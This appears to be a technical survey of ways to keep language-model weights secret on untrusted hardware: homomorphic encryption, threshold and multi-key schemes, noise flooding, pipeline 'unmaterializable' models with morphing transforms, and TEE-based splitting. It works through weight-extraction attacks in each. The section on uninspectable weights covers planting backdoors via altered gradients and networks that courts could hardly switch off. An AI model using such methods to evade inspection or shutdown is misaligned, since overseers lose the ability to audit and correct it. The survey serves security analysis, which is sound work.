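In the usual design, the customer generates and keeps the secret key. The server receives the encrypted prompt and the public evaluation keys it needs for operations such as rotation. Fan and colleagues ran all 32 layers of Llama 3 8B this way on one graphics processor, with an input of 128 tokens. Their server holds the weights unencrypted, and they explicitly exclude protecting them. *Cerium* (2025), a system for encrypted inference on several graphics processors, makes the same assumption about the weights. Its threat model also excludes a server that returns wrong results, because encryption alone does not prove that the server calculated correctly.

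This arrangement suits an owner who runs the server, but not one who rents an untrusted machine.

### When the owner encrypts the weights

CKKS can also hide the weights from the host if the owner encrypts them first. *Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data* treats this as a choice that affects only its method's latency, but encrypting the weights adds a lot of work. If the customer's input is also encrypted, every product of a weight and an activation becomes a product of two ciphertexts. Leaving the input readable saves little work, because the activations are still encrypted from the first layer onwards.

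Multiplying two ciphertexts (a₁, b₁) and (a₂, b₂) means multiplying out

(b₁ + a₁s)(b₂ + a₂s) = b₁b₂ + (a₁b₂ + a₂b₁)s + a₁a₂s².

The product of two ciphertexts has three parts instead of two, and another multiplication would make it longer still. To prevent this, the server uses an evaluation key, which contains an encrypted version of s², to convert the last part into the usual two-part form. *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026) identifies this step, called relinearisation, as one of the operations that often dominate the running time. Ordinary encrypted inference multiplies ciphertexts together only in some steps, such as when attention multiplies queries by keys. When the weights are encrypted, every multiplication by a weight matrix also involves two ciphertexts.

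Encrypting the weights also makes them take up more space. A ciphertext consists of two arrays, each with two large numbers per slot, so it stores four large numbers for every weight. With a 500-bit modulus, that comes to 250 bytes per weight, compared with 2 bytes in an ordinary 16-bit format. A model of 8 billion weights would grow from 16 gigabytes to 2 terabytes.

Two systems from 2026 reduce this burden by encrypting only part of the network. In *PrivDNN* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the owner encrypts a small set of neurons without which an image classifier performs badly. The customer receives the whole network, with these neurons encrypted and the rest readable, and runs it on their own machine. The customer multiplies the encrypted neurons' outputs by a random number and sends them to the owner, who decrypts and returns them. The customer then removes the random factor and completes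 the calculation. This reduced inference time and memory use by up to 97% in tests on five standard datasets.

This saving puts the weights at some risk. The customer can read most of the network and see the decrypted outputs of the hidden neurons. If those neurons formed a single linear layer, the customer could find their weights by solving equations. Ren and colleagues also assume that the customer does not have the owner's training data.

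The other system, described in *HE-OFT* (Kanpak, Sav and Küpçü, 2026), lets several organisations adapt a public model together without any of them obtaining the result. The only part kept secret is the shared final matrix, which turns the public model's features into a score for each class. Each organisation trains its own version of this matrix and uploads the encrypted changes, which a server combines without decrypting them. The largest public models in the paper are RoBERTa-base, a language model with about 125 million weights, and ViT-B/16, an image model with about 86 million, and all of those weights stay readable. The encrypted matrix has 768 columns and one row per class, so it has 76,800 weights for a task with 100 classes.

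Kanpak and colleagues chose the last matrix because no nonlinear function of the network comes after it. The customer can calculate everything before that point without encryption, then encrypt the features and send them to the server. If the secret weights came earlier, the rest of the network would have to run under encryption. They suggest that the same method could protect the final matrix of a text generator, but they tested only classification. The shared classifier kept 85 to 96% of the accuracy of one released openly. The method is a practical way to withhold one valuable part of a model, but it protects far less than encrypting the billions of weights in a system like that of Fan and colleagues would.

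### Who may decrypt?

When the weights are encrypted, the output is encrypted under the same key, so anyone who can decrypt the answer can also decrypt the model. The usual design avoids this problem. If the customer held this key, the weights would be protected only as long as the customer never obtained the encrypted weights from the host.

If the owner keeps the key, it has to decrypt every answer and may see the customer's results. Returning exact results can also reveal the key to the host. In the earlier example, the host already has a = 412,703 and b = 762,263. If the owner returns the exact decrypted value, 372, the host can subtract b to get a·s, then work out that s = 3. Polyakov cites a 2021 attack of this kind by Li and Micciancio on CKKS results that a key holder shares with untrusted parties. PALISADE, the software library he describes, therefore adds random noise to every value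 it decrypts.

The owner could instead put the key inside protected hardware on the host's machine, as *Towards Practical Privacy-Preserving Solution for Outsourced Neural Network Inference* (2022) proposes for image networks. The secrecy of the weights then depends on that hardware.

A group can also split the key so that no member can decrypt alone. Suppose two organisations hold s₁ = 10 and s₂ = −7, which add up to the key s = 3. The first computes as₁ = 127,030 and the second computes as₂ = 111,079, both modulo 1,000,000. Adding these to b gives 372, and neither organisation has sent the other its share. Each has to add noise to its number before sending it, because anyone could otherwise divide 127,030 by a and obtain s₁.

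This is threshold decryption. The simple version needs every member, but with Shamir sharing any t members can decrypt and fewer than t cannot. Kanpak and colleagues describe the general scheme, though their implementation requires all members. The members jointly convert the encrypted answer into a ciphertext under the customer's key, so only the customer can read it. *slytHErin* (2023) uses the same method for a neural network that a group has trained and keeps encrypted. The model stays secret as long as one member refuses to help decrypt it.

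The group cannot easily refuse to decrypt the weights, because encrypted weights look the same as encrypted answers. A dishonest server could send the group a row of the secret matrix and claim that it was a customer's result. Kanpak and colleagues prove that the group's members cannot detect this, so their scheme needs a server that follows the protocol. The scheme also returns only the predicted class, because with 768 features, a customer who received exact scores could recover the whole matrix from 769 well-chosen queries.

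Multi-key encryption does not require the parties to create a joint key beforehand. The owner encrypts the weights under its own key s₁, and the customer encrypts the input under s₂. A result that depends on both has the form (b, a₁, a₂), and decrypting it means computing b + a₁s₁ + a₂s₂, so both parties must take part. *Efficient Multi-Key Homomorphic Encryption with Packed Ciphertexts* (Chen, Dai and colleagues, 2019) presents a version of CKKS that works this way and applies it to neural networks. The scheme suits an owner and a customer who both distrust the host, since neither can decrypt the other's data alone. However, a ciphertext grows with each additional key.

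### What the noise reveals

Even when only the answer is decrypted, its noise can give away information about the weights. Suppose a server computes y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ with the secret weights 3 and 4, and a customer sets both inputs to 1. With a scaling factor of 1,000 and random errors of 2 and −5, the two ciphertexts decrypt to 1,002 and 995. The server multiplies them by its weights and adds them, and the result decrypts to

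3 × 1,002 + 4 × 995 = 6,986.

The customer rounds this to 7 and learns that w₁ + w₂ = 7, which is all that an ordinary query would reveal. The remaining −14 is noise. The customer encrypted the inputs and so knows their original errors, 2 and −5, which means that 2w₁ − 5w₂ = −14. The two equations give w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 4, so the customer has learned from one query what would normally take two.

A scheme has circuit privacy if its encrypted results reveal nothing about the server's calculation except the answer. Kluczniak (2024) emphasises in *Circuit Privacy for FHEW/TFHE-Style Fully Homomorphic Encryption in Practice* that FHE does not provide this automatically. This weakens some claims about model secrecy. Yu and colleagues aim to hide both the prompt and the weights, and base their protocol's security on that of CKKS. But the standard security of CKKS covers only encrypted data, and their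 system does not encrypt the weights.

The usual remedy is noise flooding. Before returning the result, the server adds a random number so large that the original noise makes no detectable difference to the total. Kluczniak and Santato (2025), in *On Circuit Private, Multikey and Threshold Approximate Homomorphic Encryption*, calculated how large it has to be in CKKS. The lowest

λ/2 + 3 + log₂ T + log₂ √n

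binary digits of the result become useless, where λ is the desired level of security in bits, T is the largest noise that any permitted calculation could produce, and n is the length of the polynomials. For λ = 128 and n = 32,768, this is about 75 digits even before counting T. In their examples, the total ranges from 85.5 digits for the simplest calculation to 127.5 for a model of depth 3 and width 256.

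These numbers are large compared with the precision CKKS normally uses. Polyakov gives 2⁵⁹ as the largest scaling factor in the regular version of PALISADE, so 85 digits of noise would make the answer unreadable. A high-precision version allows 2¹¹⁹ but takes about four times as long. Developers can't safely use much less noise, because Kluczniak and Santato constructed an attack that can distinguish two different calculations with the same answer if the noise is well below their bound.

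They argue that this noise is still needed when the weights are encrypted, contrary to common belief. In a multi-key system, each party has to add the noise when helping to decrypt. For 128-bit security, this requires 81 digits with two parties and one query, and 90 digits with 32 parties and 1,024 queries.

For a family of schemes that encrypt small numbers individually, Kluczniak designed an alternative, a randomised form of bootstrapping that removes the traces of the calculation in about a second per ciphertext, at a lower security level of 80 bits. Implementations sometimes omit such protection. *XONN* (2019) notes that the designers of Gazelle, an earlier system for private inference, proposed two methods for circuit privacy but included neither in their code.

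### Passing values between encryption and shares

FHE works well for matrix products but poorly for functions such as softmax, which MPC can compute more accurately. Hybrid systems therefore switch between the two in every layer. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested one such system, EncFormer, on GPT-2 and BERT models. It uses CKKS for the matrix products and MPC for softmax, GELU and normalisation. The customer holds the secret key, and the server holds the weights in readable form.

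Suppose the server has an encrypted activation of 12 and needs to apply GELU to it. Working modulo 100 for simplicity, the server draws a random number, 58, subtracts it under encryption and sends the result to the customer. The customer decrypts 12 − 58 = −46, which is 54 modulo 100. The customer's 54 and the server's 58 are additive shares of 12, so the two machines can run an MPC protocol on them. Afterwards, the customer encrypts its share of the output and sends it to the server, which adds its own share under encryption. This gives the server a fresh ciphertext with all its levels restored, so EncFormer needs no bootstrapping. But every switch requires communication. Zhu and colleagues halve the data sent at each switch by storing two real numbers in each slot, as the real and imaginary parts of a complex number.

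The random number protects the weights from the customer. *Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model*, a 2026 paper, describes a simpler method in which the customer decrypts the actual intermediate values, applies the nonlinear function and encrypts the results again. This is reasonable in that case because the model's weights are already published. With a secret model, the customer would collect inputs and outputs from inside the network, which reveal far more about the weights than final answers do.

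The server's matrix product leaves noise that masking the value does not remove, so the customer could still learn something from that noise at every switch. *XONN* describes noise flooding for this step.

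## How can a divided model be kept from fitting together outside its network?

In most volunteer training, every machine holds a complete copy of the model and processes its own share of the data, so one dishonest volunteer can keep the whole model, as Long pointed out in 2024. Pipeline division protects the weights by giving each participant only one stage, so nobody can run the model alone. Long (2025), in *A Third Path*, calls such a model "unmaterializable" because its full set of weights never exists in one place.

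### Division alone

Node0, a public training run that Pluralis held in 2025, used plain division. In it, 303 participants trained a language model with 7.5 billion weights over the internet for more than three weeks. According to Snewin's *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, a newcomer's machine first downloaded the current state of its stage from a machine already working there, at 2.4 gigabytes per layer. Each newcomer therefore started by receiving a readable copy of one piece of the model.

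A participant who leaves and rejoins may receive a different piece of the model. Returning was common in Pluralis-8B, a run with 8.6 billion weights in May and June 2026. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that 106 of the 208 clients admitted, counted by internet address, were later admitted again. Many probably had unreliable connections. But a central service sent each arrival to a stage that needed more capacity, so a returning participant could receive a stage it had not held before.

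Outsiders could join only the five middle stages of that model, which had four layers each. Someone who passed through all five would have collected 20 of the 32 layers. Pluralis ran the first and last stages itself and had machines in every middle stage, so it could have put the full weights together, although Avraham and colleagues write that no single party ever possesses them.

Pieces copied at different points in a training run don't fit together perfectly, because each update changes the weights. This gives some protection early in training, when the changes are large, but none once training is over and the network only answers queries. Long and colleagues therefore call this last stage the hardest case.

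### Changing the pieces but not the model

UPMs create a mismatch on purpose, and keep creating it after training has ended. Suppose stage 1 ends by multiplying some internal values h by a weight matrix V, and stage 2 begins by multiplying what it receives by a weight matrix U. Together they compute hVU. A morphing step changes both matrices as follows:

1. Insert an identity matrix I, which has no effect, at the boundary: hVU = hVIU.
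2. Choose a random invertible matrix T and write I as TT⁻¹.
3. Replace V with VT and U with T⁻¹U.
4. Delete T and T⁻¹.

Replacing V with VT and U with T⁻¹U leaves the output unchanged, because (hVT)(T⁻¹U) = hVU. The participant in stage 1 generates T and its inverse and sends them to the participant in stage 2. Each participant applies its transform to its own matrix and then discards the transforms. The next step starts from the changed matrices, so the transforms accumulate.

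Two-by-two matrices are enough to show the effect. Let V have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 1), let U have the rows (3, 1) and (1, 2), and let h be (1, 1). The first transform, T₁, has the rows (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). The first row of VT₁ is then

1 × (0.6, 0.8) + 2 × (−0.8, 0.6) = (−1, 2).

The second transform, T₂, has the rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0).

| Copies used | Rows of V | Rows of U | Activations sent | Output |
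|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both from time 0 | (1, 2), (3, 1) | (3, 1), (1, 2) | (4, 3) | (15, 10) |
| Both from time 1 | (−1, 2), (1, 3) | (1, −1), (3, 2) | (0, 5) | (15, 10) |
| Both from time 2 | (−2, −1), (−3, 1) | (−3, −2), (1, −1) | (−5, 0) | (15, 10) |
| Stage 1 from time 0, stage 2 from time 2 | (1, 2), (3, 1) | (−3, −2), (1, −1) | (4, 3) | (−9, −11) |

Copies of the two stages from the same time always give the right output, although the activations between them differ from one time to the next. The mixed pair gives the wrong output because stage 1 sends (4, 3), but the correct input to stage 2 is now (−5, 0).

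To repair the mixed pair, a thief needs the bridge matrix, the product of all the transforms applied between the two copies. Here it is T₁T₂, with rows (−0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, −0.8), and it turns (4, 3) into (−5, 0). A thief who is in stage 2 for the second morphing step can record T₂, but can't get T₁, because they weren't at the boundary for the first step and the honest participants have since deleted it.

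If the thief had reached stage 2 one step earlier, they would have seen T₁, the whole bridge between time 0 and time 1. Long and colleagues therefore make newcomers wait two steps before taking part, so that at least one factor of the bridge is missing. In Llama 3.2 1B, the bridge is a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix with about 4.2 million entries, too many to guess. The later copy of U doesn't determine the bridge either, since any invertible matrix would give a possible earlier version of U. A thief would have to find the bridge from other information, such as recorded activations, or retrain the mismatched pieces.

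Some boundaries have a weight matrix on only one side. The stage on the other side can then store an identity matrix, which absorbs the transforms and soon looks random. Using identity matrices on both sides doesn't work, because they would contain nothing the model has learned, so a thief could delete both and join the stages directly.

### Normalisation and skip connections

The construction requires that nothing nonlinear come between V and U, but transformer layers normally begin with a normalisation step, which is nonlinear. The common version, RMSNorm, divides each token's activations by their root mean square, which is proportional to their length as a vector. In the example, T₁ and T₂ leave this divisor unchanged because they only rotate, so (4, 3), (0, 5) and (−5, 0) all have length 5. A transform that doubled the first number would turn (4, 3) into (8, 3), which has a length of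 about 8.5, and stage 2 would divide by the wrong amount.

Long and colleagues solve this by giving the stage an extra matrix Q, which starts as a random rotation or reflection. The stage measures the length of XQ instead of X. At each morphing step, it replaces Q with T⁻¹Q, so that the transformed activations XT give

(XT)(T⁻¹Q) = XQ.

This has the same length as the original X, whatever T is. Q starts from a random point because, if it started as the identity, it would be a running record of the transforms. RMSNorm also multiplies each position by a learned scale factor, and the stage first moves these factors into U.

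Skip connections need another extra matrix. A transformer layer adds its input to the result of its attention step, and does the same for its feed-forward step. The added copy doesn't pass through any weights, so at time 1, stage 2 would add part of (0, 5), a vector in the coordinates of its left boundary, to a result in the coordinates of its right boundary. The stage therefore multiplies the copy by a matrix S, which starts as the identity. If the left boundary's transform is T and the right boundary's is R, each morphing step replaces S with T⁻¹SR.

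The extra matrix, S, makes theft harder. In a network without skip connections, a stage's entry matrix depends only on its left boundary and its exit matrix only on its right. A thief could take stage 2's entry matrix on one visit, when it matched a copy of stage 1, and its exit matrix months later, when it matched a copy of stage 3. Long and colleagues call this partial incompatibility. S depends on both boundaries at once, so the thief cannot assemble it from two such visits. Under this full incompatibility, the thief has to collect every stage within three consecutive time steps.

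A real transformer layer has two skip connections. The participant adds another random transform between the attention and feed-forward steps, so every weight matrix in the layer changes.

### Random rotations and rounding errors

Long and colleagues mainly use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without stretching it. They are easy to invert by swapping rows and columns. A participant draws each one uniformly from all orthogonal matrices of the right size, so every orthogonal T is equally likely to someone who sees only the product TW. A rotation by a tiny angle would hide very little, but drawing one is extremely unlikely when the matrices are large. When the researchers applied these transforms to random weights, the results had a cosine similarity of almost 0 with the originals, about the same as for unrelated weights.

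An orthogonal transform does, however, preserve a matrix's singular values, which are the factors by which the matrix stretches vectors along its main directions. Long and colleagues argue that what is preserved gives an attacker no useful knowledge of the weights.

They also tested transforms that stretch slightly. Apart from an overall scale, each stretching factor lies between e^(−ε) and e^ε, so ε = 0.1 allows about 10% either way. Neural networks tend to learn smooth patterns before rapidly varying ones, so the hope is that uneven stretching will add rapid variation and make mismatched stages harder to repair by training.

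Stretching greatly increases the risk from rounding. Computers store weights with limited precision, so each morphing step adds a small error, which the next one inherits. After n orthogonal transforms, the error relative to the size of the weights is at most about

n × d × u × κ,

where d is the width of the matrix, u is the rounding error of a single operation, and κ is the ratio of the weight matrix's largest singular value to its smallest. The bound grows in proportion to the number of steps. If the transforms stretch, it grows exponentially. With ε = 0.01, one transform can have a ratio of 1.02 between its largest and smallest stretching factors, and over 10,000 steps that compounds to roughly 10⁸⁷.

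Even for orthogonal matrices, the bound allows 10,000 steps at 32-bit precision to produce an error 100 times as large as the weights, if d and κ are both around 1,000 and u is around 10⁻⁸. Participants therefore keep a 64-bit copy of their stage on disk, apply every transform to that copy, and then round the result for the graphics processor, so the coarse rounding never accumulates. For 64-bit numbers u is around 10⁻¹⁶, and the bound falls to about 10⁻⁶ of the size of the weights. Converting the working weights to 64 bits for each step and then back would not achieve this, because every conversion back would add an error that carries into the next step.

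Long and colleagues tested this by applying 10,000 orthogonal morphing steps to Llama 3.2 1B and to Qwen 2.5 0.5B, another published language model, with about half a billion weights. During the process, they measured each model's perplexity on Wikipedia text and compared its output probabilities with the original's. In 32-bit arithmetic, perplexity changed by less than 0.01 and the Jensen–Shannon distance between the probabilities stayed below 0.00004, so the theoretical bound is evidently very pessimistic. In the two 16-bit formats, which are common for running large models, errors built up until the models were unusable. With the high-precision copy, both measures stayed almost constant in every format.

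The researchers calculate the overhead for one step every 30 seconds. At that rate, 10,000 steps take about three and a half days, and serving a model for a year would take about a million. After a million steps, the bound for the 64-bit copy would be about 10⁻⁴, so a year of operation looks feasible, though nobody has reported a test that long.

### Training while the coordinates change

During training, rounding matters less, because later updates correct the errors. The difficulty is that gradients and weights don't transform in the same way. If a participant replaces W with WT, the gradient G becomes G(T⁻¹)ᵀ, where ᵀ means swapping rows and columns. With a learning rate η, ordinary gradient descent then gives

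WT − ηG(T⁻¹)ᵀ.

For an orthogonal T, (T⁻¹)ᵀ is T, so the result is (W − ηG)T. This is the update the unmorphed model would have received, expressed in the new coordinates. With other transforms, the update is still valid gradient descent, but on a different network, and training takes a different course. Participants could correct for this only by storing the product of all past transforms, which would let any of them undo the protection.

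Most optimisers also use a record of earlier gradients. Momentum is a running average of them, so a participant can transform it in the same way as the gradient. Adam, a widely used optimiser, also keeps a running average of the squared gradients, called the second moment, which can't be converted this way. For example, the gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1) both have the squares (1, 1). Multiplying the gradients by T₁ gives (−0.2, 1.4) and (1.4, 0.2), whose squares are (0.04, 1.96) and (1.96, 0.04). A participant who had stored only (1, 1) couldn't tell which pair of squares to use.

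Long and colleagues therefore train with Muon, an optimiser from 2024 that stores only momentum. Before each update, Muon sets all the singular values of the momentum matrix to approximately 1. Rotating the matrix before or after this operation gives the same result, so orthogonal morphing does not change the course of training.

They checked this on three sizes of GPT-2, an older language model, beginning with the 124-million-weight version. Each model trained on 1.9 billion tokens of web text, with a morphing step every half a million tokens, or about 3,800 in all. The final losses on held-out text were as follows (lower is better):

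| Transforms | GPT-2 | GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.28 | 3.26 | 3.16 |
| Orthogonal | 3.27 | 3.26 | 3.17 |
| ε = 0.01 | 3.28 | 3.26 | 3.16 |
| ε = 0.1 | 3.66 | 3.74 | 4.48 |
| ε = 0.5 | 5.09 | 5.01 | 5.13 |

Orthogonal transforms made no meaningful difference. Larger stretching seriously degraded performance. For GPT-2 XL, the loss at ε = 0.1 corresponds to a perplexity of 88 instead of 24. With ε = 0.5, training drifted slowly for at least 100 morphing steps before it became unstable and failed. Stretching can therefore add very little extra protection, if any, during training.

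### From simulation to public networks

Long and colleagues simulated the decentralised network on a single machine in all of these experiments. They did not test attacks that infer secrets from timing or from a processor's cache.

There is also no published sign that a public run has used the transforms. Snewin describes Node0's stages, compression, joining procedure and checkpoints but mentions nothing like a morphing step. Avraham and colleagues, writing about Pluralis-8B, call UPMs an extension of the approach. They trained the model with AdamW, a variant of Adam that keeps the second moment, so the published method for training UPMs would not have worked there. A third run, Pluralis-13B, took place in September 2026. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* describes the run as a test of a new system for coordinating participants and passing data between them, and does not list the UPM paper among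 the research on which Agora is based. As far as published sources show, participants in all three runs received untransformed pieces of the model.

Adding the transforms to such a network would require changing the optimiser, how machines average their weights and how new machines join. In Pluralis-8B, each middle stage ran on about 15 machines at once, which averaged 5% of their weights every 20 training steps. An average of weights from before and after a morphing step would be useless, so every machine in a stage would have to apply the transform at the same point. New machines loaded checkpoints that Pluralis saved every 500 training steps. After a morphing step, an old checkpoint would no longer fit the rest of the model, and nobody would have the transform needed to update it.

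The compression that makes training over home connections possible is another complication. Pluralis-8B confined the trainable part of its activations to a shared set of about 51 directions out of 5,120, so machines could send about 1% of the usual data. A random rotation of all 5,120 dimensions would move the activations out of these directions unless the compression changed with it. The UPM paper does not include a method for combining the rotation with the compression. Pluralis has since found that models trained with Muon also develop the kind of weights that this compression exploits, and has built a variant of Muon, called NuMuon, that improves the compression. These results may help with the optimiser part of the problem.

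UPMs also rely on participants checking one another's work to ensure that everyone sends valid activations. Node0 checked only whether participants were running the official code, which does not stop them from copying their stage. Pluralis' *Overview* of Agora leaves defences against participants who try to disrupt training for future work.

### Weights that nobody can inspect

If nobody can assemble a model's weights, nobody can examine them as a whole. Long and colleagues acknowledge that this prevents some safety evaluations, such as checking activations for unwanted correlations. They also warn that it could help people run harmful or unregulated services without fear of a takedown or forensic investigation.

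A pipeline stops if every machine in one of its stages stops, and if those machines also delete their weights, the model is lost. But the network keeps several copies of each stage and assigns them at random, without telling participants which stage they hold. These measures protect the model against failures and thieves, but they would also make it hard for a small group of worried participants, or a court with power over only some of them, to switch it off.

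Long and colleagues propose that participants from a diverse range of stakeholders jointly monitor the model's behaviour and enforce policies on its use, and that the network continuously evaluate the model and log the results for outsiders to check. They don't explain who would choose the stakeholders or how a minority could enforce a policy that most participants opposed. Tests of behaviour can also miss a backdoor that responds only to a secret trigger. In principle, a detector that reads activations could keep working if the participants applied T⁻¹ to it at every morphing step, as they do to U. But someone inside the network would have to run the detector, and outsiders would have to trust them.

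Long argued in 2024 that an open training process matters more than access to the weights for interpreting a model's behaviour, because it removes the risk that the developer has secretly poisoned the model. In his 2025 essay, he goes further and claims that an open training process makes a model far more auditable than releasing the final weights does. Open code and data show how the training was supposed to go, but not whether every participant followed the procedure. A participant who submits altered gradients can plant a backdoor without changing the code or data.

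Developers themselves have reasons to want the whole model in one place. Snewin says the Node0 team wanted to move its checkpoints into centralised software for evaluation and further training. With a UPM, they would have to do that work inside the network.

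## Can a small trusted part protect a model that runs mostly on an untrusted machine?

UPMs suit a network in which no trusted party holds the whole model. A model owner who does hold it can keep a small but decisive part on its own server or in a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area of a processor that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The untrusted host gets the rest and does most of the arithmetic.

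### Keeping the largest components

The system in *SLIP* divides individual weight matrices with the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of components:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ.

Each component measures how far the input points in the direction v, multiplies the result by the singular value σ, and produces an output in the direction u. The u directions are at right angles to one another, as are the v directions. In important layers of several popular models, the singular values fall off roughly exponentially, so the first few components matter far more than the rest. The trusted side keeps the first k components, and the host gets the sum of the others.

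Take the matrix W with rows (6, 4) and (4, 6). Its singular values are 10 and 2, and its two components are

H = rows (5, 5) and (5, 5),
E = rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1).

If k is 1, the trusted side keeps the hidden part H, and the host gets the exposed part E. For the activations a = (3, 2), Ha is (25, 25) and Ea is (1, −1). Their sum, (26, 24), is the correct product.

The trusted side can store each hidden component as two directions and a singular value instead of a full matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with 50 hidden components (k = 50), the trusted side then does about 410,000 multiplications per token, compared with 16.8 million for the whole matrix.

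Hiding a single component is not enough. In the example, the host can see that the exposed directions are (1, −1). The hidden directions must be at right angles to these, so they can only be (1, 1). The host then needs only the size of the hidden component, which it can find with a few queries. *SLIP* therefore requires k to be at least 2. The same geometry helps the host when k is larger. With k = 50, if a square matrix E of rank 4,046 is stored exactly, the host can work out from E which 50-dimensional spaces contain the hidden directions. It then has to find only 2,500 numbers to reconstruct H, though rounding can make these spaces harder to identify.

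### Masking the activations

The two sides have to cooperate on every split matrix, and a careless exchange would give H away. If the host saw the activations before and after multiplication by W often enough, it could solve linear equations for W and subtract E. The trusted side therefore masks the activations it sends. With all arithmetic modulo 101, the steps are:

1. In advance, the trusted side draws a random mask r = (58, 71) and computes the cancellation mask Er = (−13, 13), which is (88, 13) modulo 101.
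2. When the activations a = (3, 2) arrive, it adds r and sends (61, 73) to the host.
3. The host multiplies this by E and returns (89, 12).
4. The trusted side subtracts the cancellation mask and gets (1, 100), which stands for (1, −1).
5. It computes Ha = (25, 25) itself, adds the two results to get (26, 24), and applies the layer's nonlinear function.

The host receives only (61, 73), which is as likely for any other activations as for (3, 2). As with Beaver triples, the trusted side must never reuse a mask.

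Using a fresh mask r for every new vector of activations returns much of the work to the trusted side. Computing each Er takes a full matrix product, which is the work the owner wanted to hand over. The trusted side still has to do this work, though it can do it in advance, when it is less busy.

*SLIP* simulates a simplified Llama 2 in which the trusted side performs only 1.5% of the operations. But the simulation builds its masks by combining 50 sampled noise vectors. With a fresh mask each time, the trusted side would also have to compute a full product for each of the 70 split matrices. That is about 31% of the model's matrix arithmetic, since the simulated model has 224 matrices of equal size. Combining a few stored vectors is also risky. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) breaks a similar shortcut in another design.

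### What the proof covers

Jain and colleagues prove that a semi-honest host learns nothing from the exchange except the model's input, its output and the exposed weights, which it has anyway. The simulator in their proof replaces each masked message with a random vector, which the host cannot distinguish from the real message. If the masks are truly random, the result holds however much computing power the host has. A practical system would use a pseudorandom generator, which an attacker with unlimited computing power could break.

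They extend the protocol to a malicious host by adding a check on its answers. In the example, the trusted side could draw the secret numbers z = (3, 5) in advance and compute zE = (−2, 2). It then compares two results:

3 × 89 + 5 × 12 = 327, which is 24 modulo 101,
−2 × 61 + 2 × 73 = 24.

The two results agree, so the trusted side accepts the answer. If the host had returned (90, 12), the first result would have been 27, and the trusted side would have stopped. A wrong answer has a 1 in 101 chance of passing this check. A real system uses a much larger prime p and can make s such checks at once. For a network with L layers, it then accepts a wrong result with probability at most L/pˢ.

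Both proofs assume fresh, uniformly random masks, a trusted side that the host cannot enter, and a network in which every layer is split. The complete design in *SLIP* leaves many layers entirely to the host, and the trusted side sends activations to these layers without a mask. If a single split layer lies between two unsplit ones, the host sees all of that layer's inputs and outputs and can often solve for the hidden weights as if there were no masks. A run of consecutive split layers hides the activations inside the run, but the host still sees those at either end. The proofs therefore do not directly apply to a partly split model.

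The largest assumption Jain and colleagues make is that the exposed weights help an attacker no more than ordinary queries would. They don't prove this for any language model. If the host could train a good replacement for H, the protocol would fail to protect the model even if it kept H out of every message.

### How useful is the exposed part?

*SLIP* tested how much GPT-2 Small, Phi-2 and Llama 2 7B depend on small parts of their weights. The experiments removed the largest components from one type of weight matrix in a single transformer layer and measured the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text. In each model, for at least a few types of matrix, removing fewer than ten components raised the perplexity from around 10 to thousands, on average across the layers. In tests that skipped whole layers, the early ones mattered most and the last ones somewhat less. *SLIP* therefore recommends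 splitting layers at both ends of the network.

An exposed model with a perplexity in the thousands is useless as it stands, but a thief would try to repair it. The researchers tested whether this would work by fine-tuning exposed versions of Phi-2 for ten passes through Alpaca, a public dataset of instructions and answers. They compared five ways of dividing the model against a version with random weights. Before fine-tuning, all the exposed models performed at chance. Those with 92 to 97.5% of the model on the host did not recover, but repair became easier as the host's share grew.

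The researchers attempted the repair with LoRA, which leaves the existing weights alone and trains a small low-rank addition to each matrix. LoRA is a sensible choice because the missing part of each matrix is also low-rank. But they made only a few passes through one public dataset, which is a modest effort for someone who wants a model that cost millions of dollars to train. The experiment shows that this repair failed on one small model, and the proof assumes something stronger.

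### Disguising the weights instead

A larger family of designs gives the host all the large weight matrices in disguised form. A TEE on the same device reverses the disguise after each multiplication and usually performs the nonlinear functions too. These designs suit a phone or laptop whose main processor has a TEE but whose graphics processor (GPU) has no protection of its own.

The safest disguise would be to add a completely random matrix R to the weights W. For an input X, the GPU would then return XW + XR, and the TEE would have to subtract XR. But computing XR takes as much work as computing XW, so the TEE would gain nothing. As Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, explain, published designs use changes with a simpler structure, which the TEE can reverse quickly. They identify four such changes. The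 table applies each to the earlier matrix and the input (3, 2), for which the correct result is (26, 24):

| Secret change | Rows the GPU receives | GPU's result | How the TEE restores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the columns | (4, 6), (6, 4) | (24, 26) | Swaps the two numbers back |
| Multiply the columns by 2 and 5 | (12, 20), (8, 30) | (52, 120) | Divides by 2 and 5 |
| Add 7 to one weight | (13, 4), (4, 6) | (47, 24) | Subtracts 3 × 7 from the first number |
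| Add a low-rank matrix with rows (3, 1) and (6, 2) | (9, 5), (10, 8) | (47, 31) | Computes 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7 and subtracts 7 × (3, 1) |

In the last row, the TEE needs so few steps because the added matrix is the product of a column (1, 2) and a row (3, 1). With a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a mask of rank 2, the TEE needs about 16,000 multiplications per token, while the GPU performs 16.8 million. Changes this easy to reverse leave much of the matrix's structure visible, and Zhou and colleagues extracted good copies of models from several designs that use them. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) describes a separate attack that also broke ArrowCloak, which combines three of the four changes.

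TransLinkGuard, another of these designs, disguises the weights on the GPU by secretly reordering them. The GPU can perform the attention step alone because the incoming activations are in the same order as the disguised weights. Halfway through the feed-forward step, however, the activations come out in their normal order, while the next matrix is in a secret order. The GPU has to send the activations to the TEE, which masks and reorders them. The GPU then multiplies them by the disguised matrix, and the TEE removes the effect of the mask. Someone who copies the GPU's memory gets a model that does not work without the TEE.

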